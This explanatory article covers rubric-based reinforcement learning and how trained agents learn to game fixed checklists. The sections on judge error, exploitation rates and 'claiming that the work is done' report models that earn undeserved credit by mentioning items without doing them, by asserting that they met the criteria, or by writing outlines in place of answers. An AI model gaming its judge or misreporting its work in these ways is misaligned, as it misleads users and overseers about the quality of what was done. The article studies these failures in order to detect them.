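# Box-ticking and checklist gaming by AI agents trained on fixed rubrics

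## How a checklist becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains AI language models on tasks that have no single correct answer. A rubric is a written list of criteria. The model writes an answer, a second model (the judge) checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the training software combines the results into a score. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers use the method for medical advice and research reports, and increasingly for agents, which are AI models that answer questions or carry out tasks for someone.

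An agent may learn to get criteria counted as met without supplying the quality they are meant to measure, much as a student may learn to write for the marking scheme. This behaviour, box-ticking, can raise the score while the answers get worse. How it arises depends on details such as what the criteria cover, how the software adds them up and which answers it compares.

### Why some tasks have no answer key

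*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has improved language models most where a program can do the scoring, such as a compiler for code or an answer checker for mathematics. Much valuable work can't be scored this way, and decisions are particularly difficult.

Decisions can be scored against an answer key that lists the right choice for each problem. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) describes the difficulty of doing this for a study in which language models triaged insurance claims. No key existed, and building one would have meant asking experts what they would choose for each problem. That is expensive, and the resulting key depends on which experts are asked.

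Waiting to see how things turn out is an unreliable substitute, because outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose a buyer picks the supplier with the better delivery record and a flood then closes that supplier's factory. The choice may still have been right given what the buyer knew, and a careless buyer could have done better by chance. Helzner accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. Waiting is also impractical, because training needs scores for many thousands of answers and the results of a supply contract may take a year to appear.

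Developers used to handle such tasks mainly with preference models. People compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that these models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to favor surface features such as length and formatting. The models also return a single number without showing the reasons for it.

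The idea of a rubric comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. It lists four properties: natural-language wording, organisation through explicit relationships, division into mutually independent units, and criteria that a grader can check independently and reproducibly. In the paper's finest-grained category, atomic rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, so the grader decides whether the answer has a feature, not how much of it there is.

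### Six requirements of a good decision

To write a rubric for decisions, one first needs a view of what a good decision contains. O'Reilly's *The Requirements for Decision Quality*, the online edition of a chapter from the business book *Decision Quality*, offers one designed for use before anyone acts, when no outcome is available. It divides every decision into six elements and requires quality in each:

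- **Frame:** the problem or opportunity at hand, including what exactly someone has to decide.
- **Alternatives:** the things one could do. The requirement is for creative ones.
- **Information:** what one knows or believes about matters outside one's control. It has to be relevant and reliable.
- **Values and trade-offs:** what one wants, and how much of one good thing one would give up for another.
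- **Reasoning:** the step that combines alternatives, information and values into a best choice.
- **Commitment to action:** readiness to carry the choice out, since an intention alone has little practical value.

The book's authors add a rule about how the six combine. A chart from the consulting firm behind the material, Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016), compares them to a chain whose overall quality is no better than its weakest link. A companion sheet, Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016), has the decision maker rate each requirement from 0 to 100 per cent. A rating of 100 does not mean perfection. It marks the point at which further improvement would cost more than it is worth. Written as a formula, with q₁ to q₆ for the six ratings, the rule is:

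Quality of the decision = min(q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄, q₅, q₆)

A decision with five ratings of 90 and one of 20 therefore rates 20, its lowest rating, although the average is 78. The rule is a principle of good practice, not an experimental finding. It can be doubted in marginal cases, because a thin list of alternatives does little harm when the best option happens to be on it. It is much harder to doubt in extreme cases, because excellent reasoning about the wrong question is useless.

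### The training loop, step by step

*Focal Reward* (2026) describes the typical training loop, which starts with a prompt (the task in words). The model writes several answers to it, which differ because sampling is partly random. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes runs with eight. In mathematical descriptions, researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers.

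The judge then reads each answer beside the rubric and returns a verdict on every criterion, normally 1 for met and 0 for not met. Next the software has to turn a row of verdicts into one number. The usual way is a weighted sum. In the version that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives, the reward R is:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights), cut off at 0 and 1

Here m is the number of criteria, sᵢ is the verdict on criterion i, and wᵢ is its weight. A negative weight marks a criterion that describes a fault, so a verdict of 1 on it subtracts points. The divisor includes only positive weights, so an answer that meets every positively weighted criterion and has none of the listed faults scores exactly 1. An answer that loses more points than it gains scores 0.

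Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, about five times the cautious 150 that the reference answer recommends. The rubric has six positive criteria with weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 22, and one fault with a weight of −1, for giving the full amount without mentioning the risks of overcorrection. An answer that applies the formula correctly (5 points), uses the patient's data accurately (3 points), and then orders all 780 with no warning (−1 point) earns 7 ÷ 22, or about 0.32.

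Papers differ in how they turn a checklist into a reward. In their own training runs, Gunjal and colleagues worded criteria about faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that avoiding a fault earned credit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has the judge grade each criterion from 0 to 4 and rescales the result. The rubric score makes up half of the total reward, and the rest comes from format, citation quality and use of the search tool.

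The software does not use R directly. Most of these systems apply an algorithm with the name group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which amounts to grading on a curve. It compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same prompt:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (the group's standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. An answer above the group's average has a positive advantage, and one below it has a negative advantage, however good or bad the group is overall. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the advantages, so the training favours answers only for differences that affect their scores. If all eight answers meet a criterion, or all eight fail it, that criterion has no influence on which of them the training favours.

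Finally, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with a positive advantage become somewhat more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. In the basic form of GRPO, the whole answer shares one advantage, so the sentence that earned the credit gets the same push as the sentences around it. The algorithm limits how much a single update can change the model, and developers can also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as it was before training on the rubric. The loop then repeats with new prompts. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 such steps with 64 prompts each, which produced 153,600 scored answers. No human reads that many, so in practice the judge's verdicts are the standard.

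### *Rubrics as Rewards* and its successors

Developers used written criteria in training before 2025. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the practice back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed set of principles guided an AI model's feedback on answers, and to a 2024 system that used short rules as rewards for safe behaviour. Rubrics tailored to individual questions, meanwhile, were used mostly to test models. HealthBench, for example, is a test with 5,000 clinical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians.

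Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used that sort of rubric as the reward for expert questions in medicine and science. They collected about 20,000 prompts in each field. A language model wrote a rubric for every prompt, working from a reference answer and labelling each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. Ordinary training with a checkable answer is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has only one criterion, "the answer is correct".

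They compared rubric-based rewards with those from a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric variant scored up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution, because GPT-4o-mini both judged that test and supplied the training rewards. The multiple-choice result does not have this problem. The best variant showed the judge the entire rubric and took one overall rating, rather than a weighted sum of separate scores. Gunjal and colleagues remark that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

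The weighted sum nevertheless became the standard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, still describes it as the most common way to combine verdicts. By then the method had spread widely. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) opens by remarking that rubrics are "quietly becoming reward functions". Shan and Shao tabulate 19 related methods for text, images, audio and agents, nine of which train with GRPO or an extension of it.

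Developers also use rubric rewards for large models and commercial products. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek stopped using conventional preference-trained reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The laboratory instead prepared rubric-guided training data and had the model in training also act as the judge. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) applies rubric rewards to a search product, Yuanbao Search. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a 355-billion-parameter agent model trained with rubric rewards on simulated customer-support work. After one pass through the data, its completion rate on tasks held back from training rose by 11.4 percentage points. It also improved on tests of different work, such as managing servers.

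### One rubric per prompt, or one for every decision

A fixed rubric keeps the same criteria throughout training, although some newer methods revise the criteria during training. A fixed rubric can be specific to one prompt, like the bicarbonate rubric, which fits only one patient. It can also be a single checklist that the judge applies to every prompt of a given type. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews of scientific papers, includes both kinds in its experiments. Its shared rubric captures the general requirements of a review but does not adapt to the weakness or the evidence in a particular paper.

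Gunjal and colleagues also tested a shared rubric, with generic criteria such as "response is concise". It did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which they attribute to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes that are likely in answering it. The generic criteria were also weighted equally, unlike the prompt-specific ones. This difference probably matters little, because in a separate test, removing the importance labels from prompt-specific rubrics did not lower the HealthBench score (38.8 per cent without the labels, 37.2 with them).

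Using one checklist for everything costs less than writing a rubric for each prompt, and an organisation may also want to hold all its decisions to the same standard. Good prompt-specific rubrics also rely on reference answers. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, models trained on machine-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent when the rubric writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0 per cent when it had not. A decision without an answer key has no reference answer to show the rubric writer, so a general list of what good decisions contain is the natural fallback.

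### A purchasing agent and its six criteria

An invented case will make this easier to follow. A manufacturer trains an agent to advise on purchases. Each prompt contains a file on two competing suppliers, with quotes, delivery records and notes from the factory, and the agent writes a one-page memo that recommends what to do. The company has no key of correct choices. It takes the six requirements of decision quality, writes one criterion for each, and has a judge apply the same list to every memo:

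1. **Frame:** the memo states what the company has to decide and by what date.
2. **Alternatives:** the memo names at least three alternatives.
3. **Information:** the memo cites at least two facts about each supplier from the file.
4. **Values and trade-offs:** the memo names at least one trade-off, such as price against reliability.
5. **Reasoning:** the memo gives at least two reasons for its recommendation.
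6. **Commitment to action:** the memo names a next step, a person responsible and a deadline.

The third alternative might be to split the order between the two suppliers or to postpone the purchase. Each of the six criteria has a weight of 1, so the reward is the number of criteria met divided by six. A memo that meets five gets a reward of 0.83 whichever one it misses, so the sum does not follow the weakest-link rule.

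Now let the agent write four memos on the same file. Memo A meets three criteria, memo B four, and memos C and D five each. The average is 4.25, so B falls just below it and the update makes memos like B a little less likely. Suppose, though, that the judge slips and credits B with three alternatives when it names only two. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, who study such errors in medical training, point out that one mistaken award can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage. It does so here:

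| Memo | Criteria met | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1.51 | −1.73 |
| B | 4 (credited with 5 after the error) | −0.30 | +0.58 |
| C | 5 | +0.90 | +0.58 |
| D | 5 | +0.90 | +0.58 |

Training now reinforces memo B exactly as strongly as C and D, which include the extra work, and it reinforces C and D about a third less than before.

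## What counts as box-ticking

Memo B profited from a single slip by the judge. If the judge keeps making that slip, training will make memos like B more common, and the agent will have learned to tick a box. A behaviour counts as box-ticking when it meets three conditions:

1. **Credit:** it raises the chance that the judge counts a criterion as met.
2. **Quality:** it does not raise the quality that the criterion stands for.
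3. **Training:** it is more common after training on the rubric than it was in the starting model.

The quality condition concerns the purpose of a criterion, which its wording may capture badly. The criterion "Names at least three alternatives" is meant to reward a real search for options. A memo that adds "or buy nothing" to the two suppliers satisfies the wording, but if the factory can't run without the part, the company has no more options than before. Checking this condition requires a measure of quality other than the rubric. Checking the training condition requires memos by the starting model on the same files, since a stock phrase may come from business writing that the model learned from before anyone wrote the rubric.

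The definition applies to a behaviour, not to a whole memo. A memo can contain an empty third alternative alongside a sharp analysis of delivery risk, and still be better overall than anything the starting model wrote.

### How it relates to reward hacking

Researchers use the term reward hacking when training on an imperfect measure of success leads to poor results by the standard that the designers care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the proxy, which is the reward used in training, from the true reward, and write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

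J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A change from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot cannot raise its score by doing a worse job overall. If the owner rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the second result. Roughly, omissions are harmless as long as everything left out, taken together, matters no more than any single thing left in. The purchasing rubric fails this test badly, because a supplier's solvency can matter more than all six criteria combined.

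Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards, and it is very common. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in finite environments where every randomised policy is allowed, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. Language models choose their words partly at random, so almost any rubric that falls short of the true standard is probably hackable. The term is therefore too broad to show whether a particular agent has learned to game its rubric, and Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

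*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to the one needed here. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this condition as J_true(π*) < J_true(π_ref), where π* is the best policy by the proxy and π_ref is the reference policy. It describes the condition as less strict than the 2022 definition.

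The training condition for box-ticking uses this comparison with a reference point, but it does not require overall quality to fall. An agent can learn to read delivery records better and to add empty alternatives in the same run. If the improvement outweighs the harm from the empty alternatives, the trained agent is better overall than the starting model but still ticks boxes.

### Judge error and the incomplete rubric

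An agent can gain undeserved credit in two ways. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it is not, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to separate these two cases.

A little algebra shows why the distinction matters. Let R be the reward that an answer receives, R* the reward it would receive if every verdict were correct, and Q its true quality on the same scale from 0 to 1. Then:

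R − Q = (R − R*) + (R* − Q)

The first bracket is judge error, which shrinks as a better judge brings R closer to R*. The second bracket is error from the rubric. It doesn't include the judge's verdicts, so even a perfect judge would leave it unchanged.

Nobody can observe R* directly, so Mahmoud and colleagues approximated it with a panel of three leading models from different developers. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers and took no part in training. The researchers treat it as a stronger reference, not as the truth, because its members could share blind spots with the training judge. To study the second bracket, they asked strong judges to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's, with and without the rubric. Even when the model had been trained with a strong judge, the comparing judges preferred its answers when they had the rubric and the starting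 model's when they didn't.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that required the judge to check whether something was true or that prohibited something. Rubric writers can list what an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead. Chen and colleagues add that a rubric defines what a judge attends to and so permits it to ignore everything else. A judge that applies the rubric faithfully may therefore pass an answer that a reader without the rubric would reject.

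### Two memos on the same supplier

Suppose the purchasing agent receives a file in which the cheaper supplier, X, has a good delivery record. Among the factory notes are a letter in which X asks for payment in advance and a remark that two of X's own suppliers have stopped deliveries over unpaid bills. Together they suggest that X is close to insolvency. The agent writes two memos:

| | Memo E | Memo F |
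|---|---|---|
| Frame | Met | Met |
| Alternatives | Not met: supplier X or Y | Met: X, Y or postpone |
| Information | Met: includes X's unpaid bills | Met: prices and delivery records |
| Values and trade-offs | Met: price against risk of collapse | Met: price against delivery time |
| Reasoning | Met | Met |
| Commitment to action | Not met: no next step | Met: buyer to place order by Friday |
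| Recommendation | Y | X |
| Reward | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 |

Every verdict in the table is correct, so a better judge would not change the result. If these were the only two memos in the group, memo F would have an advantage of +1 and memo E of −1. Replacing the sum with the weakest-link rule would still favor F, because with these verdicts as ratings, F's lowest would be 1 and E's lowest 0. Yet a manager could add the missing next step to memo E in a minute, but nothing in memo F would prompt anyone to look into X's finances.

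Medical schools also face box-ticking in their examinations. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes the concern that a candidate can collect many marks, miss something essential and still pass.

Memo F's perfect score does not by itself show box-ticking. Overlooking the insolvency is a serious failure, but the rubric neither rewards nor penalizes it. The third alternative, postponement, is more likely to be box-ticking. Suppose the starting model suggested postponement in 10 memos out of 100 and the trained agent suggests it in 95, but hardly any memos from either consider what a delay would cost. If postponement was not a serious option in the added cases, all three conditions hold. If the agent had instead learned to compare the delay with the stock left in the warehouse, the extra alternative would have improved the memos and would not be box-ticking.

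### Thoroughness, incompetence and lying

A thorough memo may be as long as a padded one and meet just as many criteria, but it isn't box-ticking because its additional material helps the reader decide. Honest incompetence isn't box-ticking either. If the agent misreads delivery tables exactly as often as the starting model did, its memos are wrong, but training on the rubric did not cause the error.

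Lying about work done overlaps with box-ticking. An agent that reports calling a supplier's bank when it made no call is lying. If such reports earn credit and become more common in training, they are also box-ticking. But box-ticking does not require a false statement, and every sentence in memo F could be true. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier borderline case in which models fooled the judge by adding wordy evaluations of their own answers.

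Box-ticking does not require intent either, although people who do it often know that they are doing it. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Fourth-year medical students’ experiences of diagnostic consultations*, filmed 12 students in 21 practice consultations with actors, while a clinician filled in a checklist. The students then watched the recordings and explained what they had been thinking. One had decided to "keep asking questions to make it look like you know what you are doing", and admitted that this was not clinical reasoning. Another tried to work out what the mark sheet contained. Examiners interviewed for *OSCE rater cognition* also noticed that some students performed by rote and did not respond to the patient.

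An agent can tick boxes without planning to. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, along with whatever they contain, so a closing line like "buyer to place order by Friday" can spread even if the model has no representation of a rubric. Some agents may well work out what the judge rewards, which would be a further reason not to trust them. But a definition based on intent would be hard to apply, whereas researchers can count how often a behaviour occurs before and after training.

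### Hard cases

Some decisions call for every item on the list. If the company is buying brake parts from a supplier it has never used, a memo that covers all six requirements at length may simply be thorough, even if it resembles one written for the score. One test is to delete a passage and ask whether a competent reader would now make a worse decision. Another is to change the facts in the file and see whether the passage changes too. If every memo describes a trade-off between price and reliability in the same words, even when the cheaper supplier is also the more reliable, the agent is including it to satisfy the judge.

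An agent may also meet a rubric item by accident. For example, the starting model might end one memo in twenty with a stock line that happens to name a person and a deadline. This is not box-ticking, because training has not yet affected it. It can become box-ticking, though, since GRPO can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes. If the line appears in most memos 300 steps later and nobody is more likely to act on it, the model has learned to box-tick.

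The third hard case is an expert who skips checklist items because they are unnecessary. This expert is not box-ticking, but may score lower on the checklist than a beginner. The best-known evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which medical candidates move through a series of short stations, often with actors as patients, while examiners mark them against a checklist.

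*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews with actors. An examiner scored the interviews on a yes-or-no checklist and gave overall ratings. The physicians received significantly better overall ratings than the students and residents, but significantly worse checklist scores.

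A natural explanation is that experienced doctors form a hypothesis early and skip questions that no longer matter. The evidence for this is incomplete. The physicians' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the other groups', so the claim that they were better rests on the examiners' overall ratings. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), a follow-up with groups of the same size, classified everything the doctors and students said. Questions made up 76 per cent of the students' utterances and 67 per cent of the experts', but only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that the signs of expertise were too subtle to be captured by counting.

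If an agent started out like those physicians, rubric training would push it towards the students' style. It would learn to ask questions whose answers it did not need, and those questions would meet all three conditions.

Some defenders of checklists argue that the 1999 result does not generalise. Wood and Pugh point out that it came from only two psychiatry stations. Their own study examined 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Overall ratings rose with experience while checklist scores did not at only one station, and the two rose equally at 13. This is good evidence that checklists can register progress during training. It is weaker evidence about experts, because the study included no practising physicians, the group whose checklist scores had been low in 1999.

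Other researchers blame badly built checklists. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) had four clinicians review the checklists for six cases, each with about 20 items, and pick the items that helped distinguish between competing diagnoses. Among 155 final-year students, these shorter lists separated strong from weak candidates better than the full lists did (average item discrimination of 0.42 versus 0.28). The researchers concluded that items students perform without thinking do not reflect clinical reasoning.

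Modern checklists can group related actions, grade how well a candidate performs them and give more weight to the essential ones. Homer, Fuller and colleagues (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, object that critics often picture a checklist as a row of equal yes-or-no items instead. When Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year examination with simpler weights, the pass decision changed for 3 per cent of candidates, and the measures of quality were slightly worse. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound with 45 physicians, found that a checklist could distinguish levels of expertise, and suggests that this may be because the checklist used five-point items.

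Given these replies, it is hard to argue that checklists in general penalise expertise. The replies are less reassuring about rubrics used as training rewards, because most of those rubrics still add up yes-or-no verdicts. The medical studies also tested people who had prepared for an examination, not models adjusted after every batch of scored answers.

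## Mentioning an item without acting on it

The easiest way for an agent to tick a box is to mention the item in the criterion without doing the work. In a purchasing memo, it can write that "we should weigh price against reliability" and never compare the two, or that "both suppliers' finances deserve a closer look" without examining them. Such sentences are very easy for a language model to write because ordinary business writing is full of them.

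Mentioning an item without acting on it can raise an agent's score for two reasons. The judge may mistakenly credit the agent with doing what it only mentioned. Even when every verdict is correct, the weighted sum lets a few easy mentions offset one serious omission.

### Credit for missing work

Fan and Yoon give a typical example of judge error. A patient with a stent (a small tube that keeps an artery open) asks how often to go for check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires a question about where the patient lives. The model's answer contains no questions and no schedule, only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

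Fan and Yoon then tested how much such credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers from training in which the judge had credited a certain criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it but keep general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0 per cent of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. The required content affected the verdicts, but much less than it should have. Some of the remaining credit may be deserved, if GPT-5.5 missed some of the content it was meant to delete.

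This test shows that a judge is easy to satisfy. To find out whether an agent learns to take advantage of that, Mahmoud and colleagues followed the errors through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a machine-written collection. In each field, one run had a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), but the training settings were otherwise the same. The judges on the reference panel were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

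The training judges already differed in quality on the untrained model's answers. The weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17.1 per cent of medical verdicts and 24.2 per cent of science verdicts, while the strong judge disagreed on 7.9 per cent in both fields. In science, the weak judge gave undeserved credit in 19.8 per cent of its verdicts and withheld deserved credit in only 4.4 per cent. Random errors mostly add noise to training, but if a judge is repeatedly generous in the same situations, the agent can learn to exploit that.

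### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from gaming, Mahmoud and colleagues asked what share of the agent's new credit was false. They compared its answers to 300 test prompts at successive checkpoints, 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The new credit is incorrect if all three reference judges reject it. The exploitation rate is then:

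Exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the training judge credits a purchasing memo with three of six criteria at one checkpoint: frame, information and reasoning. At the next checkpoint, it credits a memo on the same file with all six, adding alternatives, trade-offs and commitment to action. All three reference judges reject the alternatives and the commitment, while two reject the trade-off and one accepts it. With equal weights, the exploitation rate is 2 ÷ 3, or about 67 per cent. The trade-off does not count as incorrect because one reference judge accepted it. A false credit for the frame would not count either, because the training judge had already given it at the earlier checkpoint. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the overclaim fraction, which counts every criterion,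 new or old, that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

Part of the climb may come from the judge's occasional errors. The agent writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so these errors produce some false new credits even if the agent has learned nothing, and they make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. But other measurements also suggest that the agent improved in the first half of training and went on collecting false credit after the improvement had stopped. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward according to the panel rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then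 stalled and ended at 0.36 at step 450. The training judge's reward kept rising towards the end of the run. Scores on HealthBench, which a different model graded, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, they reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models received higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. Small size is therefore unlikely to explain why models in this range game their judge. The experiments did not include the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

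The other weak point is that the reference judges are language models too. To check them, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 items per field, measuring agreement by macro-F1, on which 100 is perfect. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, the strong training judge 80.2 and 80.1, and the weak judge 76.3 and 74.5. The gap of four to six points between the strong and weak judges thus accompanied a very large difference in exploitation.

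The same figures make the strong judge's results harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, because one dissenting panel member is enough to clear a credit. But the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of its 15 to 28 per cent may be the panel's mistakes. Each combination of field and judge also had only one training run. The contrast between weak and strong judges is large enough to hold despite these doubts, but the exact rates may not be reliable.

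### Three ways to earn false credit

What did the weak and strong judges get wrong? Across the four runs there were 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's explanation and the panel's and wrote a sentence on why the judge had erred, and a smaller model sorted the cases into types. The three main types would look like this in a purchasing memo (the examples are invented):

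| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the memo contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | A next step, a person responsible and a deadline | "The buyer should place the order." | The deadline |
| Content inferred but not stated | 34.6% | At least one trade-off | X's lower price in one paragraph, Y's better delivery record in another | Any statement that choosing X means giving up reliability |
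| Topic matched but not the claim | 29.4% | At least two facts about each supplier from the file | "Both quotes and both delivery records support this choice." | Every price and every delivery figure |

The largest subtype, at 32.9 per cent, was meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements. Criteria that combine several requirements, such as the one on commitment, are therefore particularly vulnerable to this. Splitting them up would help the judge, but it would also give the agent more small items to tick off.

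The mix of errors hardly changed during training or between fields, and it was similar for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. The agent apparently did not need to find new ways to mislead the judge. Instead, training produced more of the kind of answer that the judge had misread from the beginning. However, sorting errors into a few predefined types could hide subtler changes.

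### Claiming that the work is done

In a more blatant version, the answer states that it meets the criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on science questions in two stages. A model first learned to imitate finished answers from a larger model that had been shown the rubric and instructed to maximise its score. The small model was then trained with rubric rewards. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution (the probabilities of a physical system's possible states) under an additional constraint. The trained model's answer stated that it presented the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks, while another model's answer, which included the actual formulas, got 0.65.

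After 600 steps of rubric training, a keyword search flagged claims like these in 75.2 per cent of the answers. The researchers had the same judge mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that supported each credit. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and a check of its quotations lowered the score only slightly further. The judge could therefore recognise most of the empty claims once its instructions mentioned them.

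In a second run, without the instruction to maximise the score, the model learned to write outlines instead of answers. Asked to explain why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote directions such as "Discuss the performance implications" and received 30 points out of 30. Marking the responses again for evidence lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Neither habit is inevitable. Wang and colleagues also trained models to match the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on the smaller models' own drafts, then gave them the same rubric rewards. In the comparison with the first run, the keyword search flagged only 1.7 per cent of these models' answers, and the second marking lowered their average only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suspect that the finished answers used to prepare the other models already contained some claims of compliance, which those models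 copied and rubric training then reinforced.

### How easy items buy back a hard one

A perfect judge would put an end to all these false credits, but not to the effect of the weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* locates the problem in the fixed rate that each criterion earns. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i. If all weights are positive, then:

Expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

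Raising any pᵢ by ten percentage points increases the expected reward by a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight, regardless of how hard the criterion is or whether the answer meets the others. In the paper's example, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns the same reward as a reminder to drink enough. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model doesn't reliably have, while the reminder takes almost no effort. An agent that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer the decision. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not as proof that the training algorithm will find the easier route.

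Giving the important criterion more weight may not be enough. Suppose the company adds a seventh criterion, worth 3 points, to a purchasing rubric whose other six are worth 1 point each. The new criterion requires the memo to identify signs that a supplier may fail. Memo G notices the unpaid bills of supplier X but meets only two of the other six criteria, so it scores 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56. Memo H overlooks the bills but meets all six, so it scores 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. For memo G to score higher, the new criterion would need to be worth more than 4 points, and even more if the rubric had more easy items.

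Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise related objections to the sum in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They note that answers with quite different verdicts can receive the same total, and that a criterion's fixed points do not measure how well it separates good answers from poor ones. Their alternative comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate the difficulty of each question.

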